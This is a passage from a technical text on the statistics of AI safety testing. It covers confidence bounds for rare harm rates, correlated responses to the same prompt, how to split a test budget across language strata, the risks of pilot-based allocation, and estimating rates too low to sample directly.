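The sample sizes above limit the chance of passing a bad model, but they also give a good model little chance of passing. The true harm rate in English is 1 in 20,000, half the limit of 1 in 10,000, yet a run of 29,956 English tests will find no harm only 22% of the time. The other 78% of the time, the tests will fail to show that the model meets the limit.

Allowing a few failures improves the odds, at the price of more tests.

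| Failures allowed | Tests for a limit of 1 in 10,000 | Chance of passing at a true rate of 1 in 20,000 | Chance of passing at a true rate of 1 in 50,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29,956 | 22% | 55% |
| 1 | 47,400 | 31% | 75% |
| 2 | 63,000 | 39% | 87% |
| 12 | 194,400 | 82% | over 99% |

A zero-failure test plan establishes a limit with the fewest tests, but it suits only models whose true failure rate is far below the limit. To have an 80% chance of passing all 29,956 tests, a model must have a true failure rate of about 1 in 134,000. A developer who expects the failure rate in English to be only half the limit should plan for about 194,000 tests or choose a looser limit before testing begins.

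Comparing two models takes more tests still. Kaur calculates that it takes about 3,679 prompts per model to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the harm rate from 1% to 0.5%, whereas 299 clean tests are enough to show that one model's rate is below 1%. By the same formula, telling 1 in 10,000 from 1 in 20,000 would take about 371,000 prompts per model.

### Claims about several strata

A developer who publishes a separate 95% limit for each of three strata has three chances of being wrong. If the true rates are all just above the limits that a test with no failures would give, at least one published limit will be too low up to 14% of the time.

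The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted chance of error by the number of claims. With three claims, each may be wrong 1.67% of the time, so the chance that any is wrong is at most 5%, even if the errors tend to occur together. Replacing 0.05 with 0.0167 in the zero-failure formula gives 40,942 clean tests per stratum for a limit of 1 in 10,000, or 122,826 in all, which is four times the budget. If the strata are tested independently, a slightly less conservative formula gives 40,772 per stratum, only 170 fewer.

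The correction also affects the ten strata that replaced the 960 cells. At 2,995 tests each, they fit the budget, but only if the ten claims are taken separately. For all ten to hold together with 95% confidence, the developer would need 5,296 clean tests per stratum. With 3,000 clean tests each, the joint limit is about 1 in 570 instead of 1 in 1,000.

The developer can skip the correction if it makes a single claim, that every stratum is below the limit, and makes it only if all of them pass. If that claim is false, at least one stratum is above the limit, and that stratum has at most a 5% chance of passing, so 29,956 tests per stratum are enough. However, if all three true rates are half the limit, all three runs will be clean only about 1% of the time. A developer who wants to publish limits for whichever strata do well still needs the correction.

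*Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* points out that combining separate limits compounds their pessimism, so adding them up is a poor way to get one bound over all strata.

### Ten responses to the same prompt

All these numbers assume that the tests are independent. Writing a prompt often takes more work than generating a response, so testers tend to generate several responses to each prompt. Those responses aren't independent, because a prompt that has already produced one harmful answer is more likely than average to produce another.

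The within-prompt correlation $\rho$ measures this. If $q_i$ is the chance that prompt $i$ produces a harmful response, and $p$ is the average of these chances,

$$\rho = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(q_i)}{p(1-p)}$$

When every prompt has the same chance of failure, $\rho$ is 0 and a repeated response is as informative as a new prompt. When each prompt either always fails or never does, $\rho$ is 1 and repeated responses add nothing. With $m$ responses per prompt, every response is correlated with $m-1$ others, and the variance of the observed rate grows by the design effect:

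$$\text{design effect} = 1 + (m-1)\rho$$

Ten responses per prompt with a correlation of 0.3 give a design effect of 3.7, so the developer's 30,000 responses to 3,000 prompts are equivalent to about 8,100 independent ones. More responses per prompt soon stop helping, because with this correlation 3,000 prompts can never be equivalent to more than 3,000/0.3 = 10,000 independent tests. The formula also applies to prompts written from a common template. Kaur's example of 25 variants with a correlation of 0.1 has a design effect of 3.4.

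Kaur warns against putting 8,100 into the zero-failure formula, because the design effect describes variance, whereas the Clopper–Pearson bound needs a true count of independent tests. She recommends reporting both the exact bound on the actual counts and a bound from a model of the dependence, such as the beta-binomial, in which the chance of failure varies between prompts according to a beta distribution. The choice of method matters a good deal when none of the 30,000 responses is a failure.

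| How the tester treats 30,000 clean responses to 3,000 prompts | 95% limit |
|---|---|
| As 30,000 independent tests | 1 in 10,000 |
| Beta-binomial model, correlation 0.3 | 1 in 4,300 |
| As 8,100 independent tests | 1 in 2,700 |
| As 3,000 prompts, with no assumption about correlation | 1 in 1,000 |

The correlation can be estimated only from failures, so a developer whose run has none must use a value from an earlier model or assume a high one. If neither is defensible, only the last row is safe.

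Published results can leave it unclear whether a failure rate applies to prompts or to responses. Kaur cites the model card for Claude 2, an Anthropic model from 2023, which reports that 4 of 328 prompts led to a response judged more harmful than a standard refusal. Anthropic had sampled five responses per prompt, 1,640 in all. The share of prompts that failed is 1.2%, with a 95% interval from 0.33% to 3.09%. The share of responses that were harmful matters more to users, and in this sample it could be anywhere from 0.24%, if each of the four prompts produced one harmful response, to 1.2%, if each produced five.

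### What repeated sampling has found

Several studies from 2025 and 2026 sent the same prompt to a model many times. *The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2026; first released in December 2025) tested four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters on 876 harmful requests. Each model answered every request 20 times, with five random seeds at each of four temperature settings, which control how random the output is. A grading model labelled each response as a refusal, partial help or full compliance. Depending on the model, 18 to 28% of requests received more than one label.

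Part of this instability comes from the labeling. On average across the models, 24.9% of prompts changed label, but only 11.4% did when partial help counted as refusal. The grader also sometimes gave different labels to identical responses. The instability was concentrated in certain topics. For Llama 3.1 8B, 89% of the copyright requests were unstable, while none of the 15 self-harm requests were. The within-prompt correlation may therefore differ between types of harm, so a developer should not assume one value for all strata.

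Larsen concludes that one response per prompt is too few. For Llama, a single response matched the majority label of five responses 98.7% of the time at temperature 0, but 90.3% at temperature 1. This is a good reason to collect several responses per prompt when classifying each prompt as safe or unsafe, but not when estimating a harm rate, because the errors on individual prompts average out.

In *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery*, Broadwater and Broadwater (2026) ran 5,694 prompts from a safety benchmark five times each, then 150 times each in a separate run. For Qwen 2.5 7B, the share of unsafe responses was 7.50% in the first run and 7.54% in the second, but the number of prompts with at least one unsafe response rose from 771 to 1,554. For Gemma 3n, the share stayed at 0.63% while the number of such prompts rose from 84 to 290.

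A beta-binomial model fitted to the Qwen counts gives a within-prompt correlation of about 0.6. At that value, the shallow run's 28,470 responses are equivalent to about 8,400 independent ones, and the deep run's 854,100 to about 9,400. Thirty times as many responses therefore make the estimate for this kind of prompt only slightly more precise. The benchmark's requests are designed to draw out harmful responses, so the correlation in everyday traffic could be quite different.

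Sampling many responses to each prompt is much better than sampling one at finding prompts that fail rarely. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* sampled 10,000 responses to each of 313 harmful queries. When Llama 3.1 8B gave one response per query, always choosing the most likely next token, it answered 1.6% of the queries harmfully. When it gave 10,000 randomly sampled responses per query, 74.0% of the queries produced at least one harmful answer. For Olmo 3 7B, the figure rose from 0.3% to 17.9%. Even a query with a very low failure rate will probably fail at least once in so many tries, so these increases matter mainly for attackers, who can keep asking.

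*Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (Broadwater, 2026) makes a stronger claim for repeating each prompt. On 90 prompts with three responses each, Gemma 3n scored 0.978 out of 1 for safety and OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS 20B scored 0.989. With 100 responses per prompt, Gemma failed 19.5% of the time and GPT-OSS 7.8%. Broadwater concludes that tests with few responses per prompt hide large differences in reliability.

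Repetition alone can't explain that result. Both tests used the same prompts and temperature, so their average scores should have been about the same. The shallow test gives half marks for failing to refuse clearly. Scoring Gemma's 100 responses per prompt the same way gives about 0.88. The gap between 0.88 and 0.978 is roughly six standard errors, which is too large for chance, so something else about the generation or grading probably differed between the two tests.

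### New prompts or more responses

If new prompts are free, the developer should use each one once. *Language Model Maps for Prompt-Response Distributions via Log-Likelihood Vectors* (2026) derives this for a related estimate. With $T$ responses in total and $m$ per prompt, the variance is

$$\frac{m V_{\text{between}} + V_{\text{within}}}{T}$$

where $V_{\text{between}}$ is the variance between prompts and $V_{\text{within}}$ the variance among responses to one prompt. Only the first term depends on $m$, and it is smallest when $m = 1$. A developer with a log of millions of prompts is in this position.

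Prompts that native speakers have to write and check are expensive. *Escaping the Mode Lottery* (2026), which concerns training rather than testing, divides the variance in the same way and sets a budget in which each prompt costs $C_p$ and each response $C_r$. Minimising the variance under that budget gives

$$m = \sqrt{\frac{C_p}{C_r}\cdot\frac{1-\rho}{\rho}}$$

If a prompt costs 20 times as much as a graded response and the correlation between responses to the same prompt is 0.3, about seven responses per prompt is best. On the same budget, this gives about half the variance of one response per prompt. With a correlation of 0.6, the best number falls to about four.

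Testers can estimate the correlation from a pilot of a few dozen prompts if failures are common enough to appear in it. In other kinds of test, differences between prompts often account for most of the variance in scores. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) attributes about 80% of the variance in scores on a multiple-choice knowledge test to differences between questions. Collecting more answers to the same questions would not reduce that part of the variance.

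Repeating prompts also makes sense when no more are available. A stratum such as messages with signs of psychosis may contain only a few hundred usable conversations, and ten responses to each will give more information than one. Developers can also repeat a prompt that is known to fail to check whether an update has fixed it. If the prompt used to fail one time in 100, the developer needs 299 responses without a failure to show that it now fails less often.

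### How much a clean result should change beliefs

A confidence bound excludes harm rates that would make the observed result surprising. Kaur asks how far a clean result should shift the odds between two specific possibilities: that the harm rate is at an elevated level $p_u$, or that it is at an acceptable level $p_s$. In most of her examples $p_s$ is half of $p_u$. The odds after $n$ clean tests are

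$$\text{new odds of elevated risk} = \text{old odds} \times \left(\frac{1-p_u}{1-p_s}\right)^n$$

If the two possible rates are 1% and 0.5%, 138 clean prompts halve the odds of elevated risk. Someone who thought the two rates equally likely should then put the probability of elevated risk at one third. Cutting the odds tenfold takes 458 clean prompts. For rates of 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 20,000, halving the odds takes 13,862 clean prompts and cutting them tenfold takes 46,049.

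The two methods can seem to disagree because one sets an upper limit on the rate and the other compares the odds of two specific rates. After 138 clean tests, the 95% limit is 2.1%, above both of the rates being compared, although the odds of the higher rate against the lower have halved. After 29,956 clean tests, the limit is 1 in 10,000, but the odds of that rate against 1 in 20,000 have fallen only by a factor of 4.5. The bound's 5% error rate is not the probability of the higher rate, which should still be 18% for someone who began with even odds and 69% for someone who began at ten to one in its favour.

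A bound can therefore be a bad guide to a decision. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that using 95% upper limits out of caution may backfire when they are used in later calculations. Suppose an old model has had two failures in 63,000 tests and a new one none in 3,000. Their 95% upper limits are 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000, so a developer who compares limits will keep the old model, although the data give no evidence that the new one is worse. The developer could instead state a prior, but a sceptical regulator may not share it.

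Kaur also uses the formula to show what a test set can achieve. If a tester can run at most 100,000 independent trials, a clean result can halve the odds only when the elevated rate is above about 1.4 in 100,000. Below that rate, she argues, developers should look for other kinds of evidence instead of asking for larger benchmarks.

The boundary depends on each of these choices. Requiring a tenfold cut in the odds raises it to 4.6 in 100,000, close to the assistant's true rate in English. Raising the ceiling to a million trials lowers it tenfold, and OpenAI's researchers have already analysed 1.3 million conversations for their deployment simulations. Correlated prompts raise it. A stricter grader that counts borderline responses as harmful raises the measured rate and can bring a type of harm above the boundary, but the claim then covers a broader kind of harm.

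Kaur's required cut in the odds depends on how bad each mistake would be. If releasing an unsafe model is 100 times as bad as delaying a safe one, and the odds that the model is unsafe start even, they have to fall to 1 to 100 before release makes sense. That takes 915 clean prompts when the elevated rate is 1%, and 92,097 when it is 1 in 10,000.

For rare harms, a single failure is much stronger evidence than a clean run. If the true failure rate is either 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 20,000, a clean run of 520 prompts lowers the odds of the higher rate by less than 3%, while one failure nearly doubles them. If the two possible rates are instead 1% and 0.5%, one failure in 520 prompts favours the lower rate by about seven to one, because the higher rate would produce about five failures on average.

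Skilled attackers can provide stronger evidence than a fixed list of prompts. Suppose a team of testers would break an unsafe model in 90% of campaigns and an acceptable one in 10%. If one campaign fails to break the model, the odds that the model is unsafe fall ninefold. It would take about 4,400 prompts with no unsafe response to lower the odds as much, if an unsafe model fails on 1 in 1,000 prompts and an acceptable one on 1 in 2,000. If the team would break the acceptable model 85% of the time, a failed campaign cuts the odds by only a third. The whole campaign counts as one trial, however many prompts it contains, because the testers choose each prompt based on the last answer. To measure their success rate against an unsafe model, they first have to try their methods on one that is known to be unsafe. Kaur finds that almost no laboratory reports that rate.

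## Dividing a fixed test budget among strata

Showing that fewer than 1 in 10,000 English responses are harmful would use almost all of the developer's 30,000 tests, leaving few for the other two language strata, which also need them. The best division depends on what the developer wants to know. Estimating the overall rate of harmful responses precisely takes many English tests, because English makes up 80% of use, but finding a useful upper limit on the rate for speakers of low-resource languages takes thousands of tests in a stratum with only 5% of use.

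The table lists the main allocation rules. $W_h$ is a stratum's usage weight, $c_h$ is the cost of one graded test there, and $S_h = \sqrt{p_h(1-p_h)}$ is the standard deviation of its results.

| Rule | Tests in proportion to | Aim |
|---|---|---|
| Proportional | $W_h$ | A sample with the same mix as real use |
| Equal | The same number for every stratum | The same zero-failure bound everywhere |
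| Power | $W_h^a$, with $a$ between 0 and 1 | A compromise between proportional and equal |
| Neyman | $W_h S_h$ | The smallest variance of the overall estimate |
| Neyman with unequal costs | $W_h S_h/\sqrt{c_h}$ | The smallest variance for a given sum of money |
| Minimax | $S_h^2$ | The smallest standard error in the worst-measured stratum |

The first three rules need no knowledge of the harm rates. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* shows that one of them, proportional allocation, minimises the margin of error from Hoeffding's inequality, which holds whatever the rates in the strata are. For rare harms, this margin is too wide to be useful. With 30,000 tests, it is 0.0078 at 95% confidence, which is 75 times the assistant's overall harm rate.

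### Deriving Neyman allocation

The variance of the overall estimate is the sum of $W_h^2S_h^2/n_h$ over the strata. Adding one test to stratum $h$ reduces it by

$$\frac{W_h^2S_h^2}{n_h} - \frac{W_h^2S_h^2}{n_h+1} = \frac{W_h^2S_h^2}{n_h(n_h+1)}$$

If one more test would save more in English than in another stratum, the developer should move a test to English. At the best division the savings are equal, which means that $W_hS_h/n_h$ is practically the same in every stratum. For a budget of $n$ tests,

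$$n_h = n\,\frac{W_hS_h}{\sum_k W_kS_k}$$

A stratum gets more tests if it is large, because its errors then count for more in the average, or if its results vary a lot.

The formula rarely gives whole numbers. Morikawa and colleagues prove that a tester gets the best whole-number division at every budget by starting with one test per stratum and assigning each further test to the stratum where it most reduces the variance of the estimate. The procedure is identical to the Huntington–Hill method for dividing seats in the US House among the states.

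When costs differ, the tester divides each saving by the cost of the test, which puts $\sqrt{c_h}$ in the denominator of the rule.

### The assistant's 30,000 tests

The next table applies the rules to the assistant, using its true harm rates. Each cell gives the number of tests and, in brackets, the 95% zero-failure bound they would support. The power rule uses $a = 1/2$. The last column compares the variance of the overall estimate with its variance under proportional allocation.

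| Rule | English | Other well-resourced | Low-resource | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional | 24,000 (1 in 8,000) | 4,500 (1 in 1,500) | 1,500 (1 in 500) | 100% |
| Equal | 10,000 (1 in 3,340) | 10,000 (1 in 3,340) | 10,000 (1 in 3,340) | 105% |
| Power | 17,825 (1 in 5,950) | 7,719 (1 in 2,580) | 4,456 (1 in 1,490) | 76% |
| Neyman | 19,420 (1 in 6,480) | 5,150 (1 in 1,720) | 5,430 (1 in 1,810) | 73% |
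| Minimax | 1,305 (1 in 440) | 2,611 (1 in 870) | 26,084 (1 in 8,710) | 728% |

Neyman allocation has the lowest variance of the three rules. It has 27% less variance than proportional allocation, so the developer would need about 41,000 proportionally allocated tests to match it. Equal allocation has 44% more variance than Neyman allocation, but its weakest zero-failure bound is the strictest of the three, and nearly seven times as strict as the weakest one under proportional allocation.

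The bounds in brackets are the strongest that a rule could establish, and the developer should not expect to achieve them. The true failure rate in the low-resource languages is 1 in 1,000, so 5,430 tests there would produce no failures only 0.4% of the time.

In this example, Neyman allocation gives the low-resource languages more than three times their proportional share because they are much riskier than English. If they were as safe as English, they would get about the same share as under proportional allocation. A very small stratum gets few tests even if its harm rate is high. Suppose the developer adds a stratum with 0.01% of use and a harm rate of 1%, such as messages with signs of psychosis. Neyman allocation gives it 34 of the 30,000 tests. If none of the 34 found harm, the developer could conclude only that the harm rate is below 8.4%. Morikawa and colleagues warn of this effect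 and recommend a minimum number of tests for each stratum.

The power rule does almost as well as Neyman allocation here without using the harm rates. The two match when every stratum contributes the same amount of harm, so that $W_hp_h$ is constant. The assistant's strata contribute 40, 15 and 50 harmful responses per million, which is close enough to equal for the two rules to perform similarly. If most harm came from English, the power rule would take tests away from English, where they are most needed.

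Equal allocation can also do far worse than it does here. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* estimates GPT-5.5's accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions, with strata based on the model's stated confidence. With 200 human labels, the typical error was 4.56 percentage points under equal allocation, 2.46 under proportional allocation and 2.41 under Neyman allocation with the true variances. Most answers fell into a few large strata, so equal allocation put many labels in small ones that barely affected the average.

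Adjusting the allocation for unequal costs can weaken safety claims about small groups. Suppose a response in a low-resource language costs four times as much to grade as any other, and the developer's budget would pay for 30,000 English tests. The Neyman proportions, which ignore cost, would give the low-resource languages about 3,520 tests. Adjusting for cost reduces this to about 2,300 and cuts the variance of the overall estimate by a tenth, but it raises the zero-failure bound on the failure rate in those languages from 1 in 1,170 to 1 in 770.

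### What counts as the worst stratum

A minimax rule makes the worst result across the strata as good as possible, so the allocation depends on how the developer measures "worst". The version in the table equalises the standard errors. It gives English only 1,305 tests because the estimate of a rate near zero varies little from sample to sample. This is a poor choice for a safety claim, since even if none of those tests found harm, they would only show that the harm rate in English, which makes up 80% of use, is below 1 in 440.

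Measuring each standard error relative to the stratum's own rate nearly reverses the division. English would get about 19,360 tests and the low-resource languages about 970, and each stratum would produce about one harmful response on average. Equal allocation is the minimax rule if "worst" means the loosest zero-failure bound. A developer can set stricter limits where harm is more severe. It should then divide the tests in inverse proportion to the limits, so that a run with no harmful responses is enough to meet each one. A stratum with half the limit of another would get twice as many tests.

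### Why a clean pilot misleads

Neyman allocation requires the harm rates that the tests are supposed to measure. The usual solution is to run a small pilot in each stratum, estimate $S_h$, and divide the remaining tests accordingly. When harms are rare, most pilots contain no failures, so the estimate of $S_h$ is zero.

Suppose the developer runs 1,000 pilot tests in each language stratum. In 54% of repetitions, harmful responses appear only in the low-resource languages. The estimated variance in the other two strata is then zero, so the formula assigns all 27,000 remaining tests to the low-resource languages. The overall estimate has almost ten times the variance it would have under proportional allocation, because the rate for 80% of use is estimated from only 1,000 tests.

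In another 32% of repetitions, no stratum's pilot produces a harmful response, so the formula divides zero by zero. In 5%, the low-resource pilot produces no harmful responses but another pilot does, so the worst stratum gets no further tests.

A longer pilot would not solve the problem, because it would need about 60,000 English tests, twice the whole budget, for a 95% chance of at least one harmful English response. The developer therefore has to use outside information about the rates or a rule that never treats a stratum as perfectly safe just because the pilot found no harmful responses in it.

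Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Speculative Evaluation of Stochastic LLMs*, found the same weakness when they used a pilot to divide repeated runs among the tasks of a benchmark. They used six open models and 18 groups of questions in mathematics, science and programming. A task that the model always solved or always failed in the pilot typically got only the single extra run the rules required. Even with the best pilot length chosen in hindsight, this method reduced the variance by only 6 to 9% compared with running every task equally often. Dividing the runs according to the true success rates would have reduced it by about 60%.

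### Minimum sizes and smoothed rates

The simplest remedy is to set a minimum number of tests for every stratum. To conclude that a stratum's harm rate is below 1 in 1,000 when its tests find no harm, the developer needs at least 2,995 tests in that stratum. Starting from proportional allocation, the developer therefore raises the low-resource languages from 1,500 tests to 2,995 and divides the other 27,005 between the remaining strata in proportion to use. This cuts the variance of the overall estimate by 21%, which is most of the reduction Neyman allocation achieves, and it requires no estimate of the harm rates. If all three strata had the same harm rate, the minimum would raise the variance by only 3%.

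Smoothing prevents the estimated variance from reaching zero. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* uses

$$\tilde p_h = \frac{x_h + 1/2}{m_h + 1}$$

where $x_h$ is the number of failures among the $m_h$ pilot tests in the stratum. (The original counts correct answers, but the formula works the same way for failures.) After 1,000 clean pilot tests, the smoothed rate is 0.0005. If all three pilots are clean, the smoothed rates are equal and the remaining tests are divided in proportion to use. If the only harmful response turns up in a low-resource language, the final division is about 21,840, 4,910 and 3,250, with 23% less variance than proportional allocation. The unsmoothed formula would have produced the disastrous division described above from the same pilot.

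A developer can also use rates from an earlier model. These rates don't have to be very accurate, because the formula takes their square root. If the developer estimates a harm rate of 0.00025 for low-resource languages when the true rate is 0.001, those languages get about 2,980 tests instead of 5,430, and the variance is only 7% above the minimum. Larger errors can still raise the variance much more, so it makes sense to combine earlier rates with a minimum number of tests for every stratum.

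Shen and colleagues replace the separate estimates with a shared model, which assumes that the success rates of all tasks come from one beta distribution. They estimate the distribution's mean and spread from the pilot results of all tasks, then calculate each task's expected variance from the distribution and the task's own results. A task with no failures in its pilot therefore still has a positive expected variance. Across 107 combinations of model and benchmark, the variance of the average score fell by 12.8% with eight runs per task and by 33.6% with 64.

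Most of that gain seems to come from avoiding zeros. A version that smoothed each task separately reduced the variance by 10.4% and 33.0%, although the researchers chose its settings in hindsight, which gave it an advantage. They tested ordinary correctness, not harm.

### Using a smaller model as a guide

A cheaper model may show where results vary most before anyone grades the main model. *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* uses the smaller model that forms its strata, called a surrogate, to divide the tests as well. The surrogate answers every question ten times. The method then calculates $q_h$, the average share of answers in stratum $h$ that agree with the most common one, and gives the stratum tests in proportion to

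$$N_h\left(\sqrt{q_h(1-q_h)} + \delta\right)$$

Here $N_h$ is the number of questions in stratum $h$, and the offset $\delta$ ensures that a stratum still gets tests when the surrogate's outputs all agree.

The experiments used four sets of questions with known answers: MMLU-Redux and MMLU-Pro on academic subjects, GPQA-Diamond on graduate-level science, and MMBench on images. With 70 labels, the method's mean squared error was up to 28% lower than that of simple random sampling. The method needed 15 to 28% fewer labels to reach the same precision.

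On MMLU-Redux, the researchers also compared allocation rules while keeping the strata fixed. The table shows averages over budgets of 50 to 800 labels.

| Rule | Mean squared error compared with simple random sampling |
|---|---|
| Equal | 90.9% |
| Proportional | 91.4% |
| Power, $a = 1/2$ | 86.3% |
| Surrogate-based | 83.7% |
| Neyman with true variances | 82.8% |

The small differences between rules deserve little weight. At 100 labels, the surrogate-based rule scored 80.7% and Neyman allocation with the true variances scored 85.7%. Neyman allocation with the true variances should be at least as good as any other rule for the same strata, so the gap is probably mostly chance. The power rule, which needs no surrogate, came within three points of the surrogate-based rule on average.

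These experiments measured accuracy on questions that models often get wrong, and the published settings would not suit rare harms. The offset is 0.75, whereas $\sqrt{q_h(1-q_h)}$ can never exceed 0.5, so no question can be more than 1.67 times as likely to be selected as another. If the developer put the assistant's true harm rates into this formula in place of $q_h$, the low-resource languages would get about 1,545 tests, barely more than the 1,500 they would get under proportional allocation. A developer would need a much smaller offset and, because a model can give the same harmful answer every time, a surrogate that signals harm rather than inconsistency, such as an earlier model's failures.

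### Drawing the variance at random

TS-Neyman, the method that Morikawa and colleagues propose, maintains a probability distribution over each stratum's possible variances instead of relying on a single estimate. It starts with at least two tests per stratum. Before each further test, it draws one variance from every distribution, calculates the saving that each draw implies, and tests the stratum with the largest saving. A stratum with few tests has a wide distribution, so its drawn variance will sometimes be high enough for it to be tested again. This is a form of Thompson sampling, a method for making decisions while still learning about the options.

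The researchers compared it with other rules at budgets of 100 to 2,000 labels. One test used an invented population with five strata and error rates from 2 to 35%. Another used CivilComments, a collection of online comments, with strata based on how confident a text classifier was in its labels. The classifier was wrong on 31% of comments in the least confident stratum and 2% in the most confident one. The table gives each rule's mean squared error divided by the error of Neyman allocation with the true variances.

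| Rule | Invented population | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|
| TS-Neyman | 0.99 to 1.14 | 0.90 to 1.08 |
| Equal | 1.36 to 1.49 | 1.01 to 1.21 |
| Pilot, then Neyman with estimated variances | 3.8 to 37.9 | 1.3 to 15.7 |
| Largest estimated saving at each step | 4.7 to 78.8 | 1.8 to 33.6 |

The last rule is TS-Neyman without the random draws, and under it an early mistake can persist. On CivilComments, its error was 1.8 times that of the ideal division with 100 labels and 33.6 times with 2,000. The ideal division's error should have shrunk about twentyfold over that range, so the extra 1,900 labels hardly improved the rule's estimate. The rule put about 1,500 labels into the least confident stratum, while TS-Neyman and the ideal division each put about 700 there.

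Equal allocation did much better than either rule that relied on unsmoothed estimates. On CivilComments, equal allocation was the same as proportional allocation because the five strata were the same size. A developer with little pilot data therefore risks more by using noisy variance estimates than by ignoring variances.

Morikawa and colleagues did not test error rates below 2%, which is at least 20 times the harm rate in any of the assistant's strata. Their formulas suggest that TS-Neyman would cope with a long run of harmless responses. While no stratum has a failure, the typical variance that TS-Neyman draws for a stratum shrinks roughly as $1/n_h$, so the implied reduction in the overall estimate's variance from one more test is roughly proportional to $W_h^2/n_h^3$. Keeping these reductions equal across strata divides the tests in proportion to $W_h^{2/3}$, which is a power allocation.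 The assistant's strata would get about 20,200, 6,620 and 3,180 tests.

The first failure is harder to handle because its effect depends on the starting distribution. If that distribution counts as half a failure, the first real one triples the variance that TS-Neyman typically draws. If it counts as 0.0002 of a failure, the first real one multiplies that variance by 5,000, and TS-Neyman could assign many tests to that stratum, much as the simpler rules do.

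### What the replication study adds

Asgari and colleagues compared 13 ways of selecting tests for 17 code classifiers. Some classifiers recognised equivalent code, and others detected security vulnerabilities or technical debt, meaning shortcuts that make code harder to maintain. They ran each method 30 times at budgets from 50 to 800 tests.

At 200 tests, Neyman allocation was unreliable across all three tasks. Its typical error for technical debt ranged from 0.022 to 0.074, depending on the score that defined the strata, compared with 0.034 for simple random sampling. For vulnerabilities, its error ranged from 0.029 to 0.059, again compared with 0.034. The two methods that spread their strata widely over the scores performed best overall. One had errors of 0.021 to 0.030 for technical debt and 0.028 to 0.033 for vulnerabilities. These methods also define their strata differently, so the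 comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the allocation rule.

The study also shows that a method can find many failures and still estimate the failure rate badly. When models had to recognise equivalent code, a method that favoured risky-looking cases found 71 to 97 failures in 200 tests, compared with about 41 for simple random sampling, but the error in its estimated failure rate was more than three times as large. Such a method suits a developer who wants examples of failures to fix. The models were wrong on 1 to 58% of inputs, so the study, too, tested ordinary accuracy rather than rare harm.

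### When results decide who gets more tests

The usual estimates and bounds assume that the tester fixed the number of tests in each stratum in advance. Adaptive allocation violates this assumption and can bias the estimates. Suppose the true failure rate in the low-resource languages is 0.001, and the developer runs 1,000 tests there, stops if all are clean, and otherwise runs 27,000 more. The first 1,000 tests are all clean 37% of the time, which gives an estimated rate of zero. The rest of the time, the large second sample dilutes the failures that triggered it. Pooling all the results gives an average estimate of 0.00065, 35% below the true rate.

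*From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* avoids this bias by counting the pilot results only for the cases the tester examined and using the later sample to estimate the rest of the stratum. A pilot of 1,000 drawn from a log of a million responses therefore has almost no weight. Shen and colleagues instead give the pilot a fixed share of the final estimate, such as 10%, and the later sample the rest. The combined estimate is unbiased as long as the tester chooses the share before seeing any results.

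An unbiased estimate does not guarantee a valid upper bound. The stopping rule above gives the developer two chances to publish a bound that is too low, just as extending a run after a failure does. If the true harm rate is 0.003, the published bound is too low about 9% of the time, but the developer would report an error rate of 5%.

Morikawa and colleagues prove that TS-Neyman's estimate approaches a normal distribution as the number of tests grows, which supports using ordinary confidence intervals when there are many failures. But under Neyman allocation, the assistant's 30,000 tests would produce about seven harmful responses on average, about five of them in one stratum, which is too few for the normal approximation to be reliable.

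The safest solution is to use the pilot only for planning. After the pilot, the developer fixes the remaining sample sizes, draws new responses, and calculates its bounds from those responses alone. Given those sizes, the Clopper–Pearson bound for each stratum is valid whatever the pilot showed. A pilot of 3,000 uses a tenth of the developer's tests, which raises the zero-failure bounds by about 11% if each stratum's share of the tests stays the same.

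A developer who wants to use every result needs a limit that stays valid when the data are checked several times. A confidence sequence is a set of limits that hold simultaneously at every sample size. A simpler version sets two checkpoints in advance, say at 1,000 and 28,000 tests, and allows a 2.5% chance of error at each. After 1,000 tests with no failures, the limit is then 1 in 270 instead of 1 in 330.

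## Estimating rates too low for direct sampling

Even with Neyman allocation, the assistant's 30,000 tests would produce only about seven harmful responses. If harm were a hundred times rarer, at about one response in a million, the same tests would usually produce none, and it would take about 3 million responses, none of them harmful, to show that the rate is below one in a million. A developer who can't run that many tests can make failures more common in the sample than in real use and correct for the difference afterwards. The developer can also measure failures where they are common and extrapolate to where they are rare.

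### Rare prompts and rare responses

A harm rate of one in a million can come from a few prompts that always produce a harmful response or from many that rarely do, and most real cases probably lie in between. For example, one prompt in a thousand might produce a harmful response once in a thousand tries.

A developer can get an idea of which case applies by resending prompts that have failed before. If a randomly drawn prompt has just produced a harmful response, the chance that its next response is also harmful is

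$$\frac{\mathrm{E}[q_i^2]}{\mathrm{E}[q_i]} = p + \rho(1-p) \approx \rho$$

where $q_i$ is the elicitation probability of prompt $i$, E is the average over prompts, $p$ is the harm rate and $\rho$ is the within-prompt correlation. If most failed prompts fail again, the developer needs a way to find risky prompts. If few do, it needs a way to draw rare responses.

### Testing risky prompts more often

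Suppose the developer has a log of a million English prompts, and 50 of them would draw a harmful response from the new model. A small model gives every prompt a risk score, and the 10,000 highest-scoring prompts include 45 of the 50. The developer can run 10,000 English tests. A simple random sample of that size would include none of the 50 prompts 61% of the time. If the developer instead splits the tests equally between the 10,000 highest-scoring prompts and the rest, it will find about 22 of the 50.

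| Group | Prompts | Would fail | Tests | Inclusion probability | Each failure counts as |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High score | 10,000 | 45 | 5,000 | 1 in 2 | 2 |
| Low score | 990,000 | 5 | 5,000 | 1 in 198 | 198 |

The raw failure rate in this sample is far too high because risky prompts make up half of it. The Horvitz–Thompson estimator corrects for this by dividing each result by the prompt's inclusion probability $\pi_i$:

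$$\hat p = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{sample}} \frac{y_i}{\pi_i}$$

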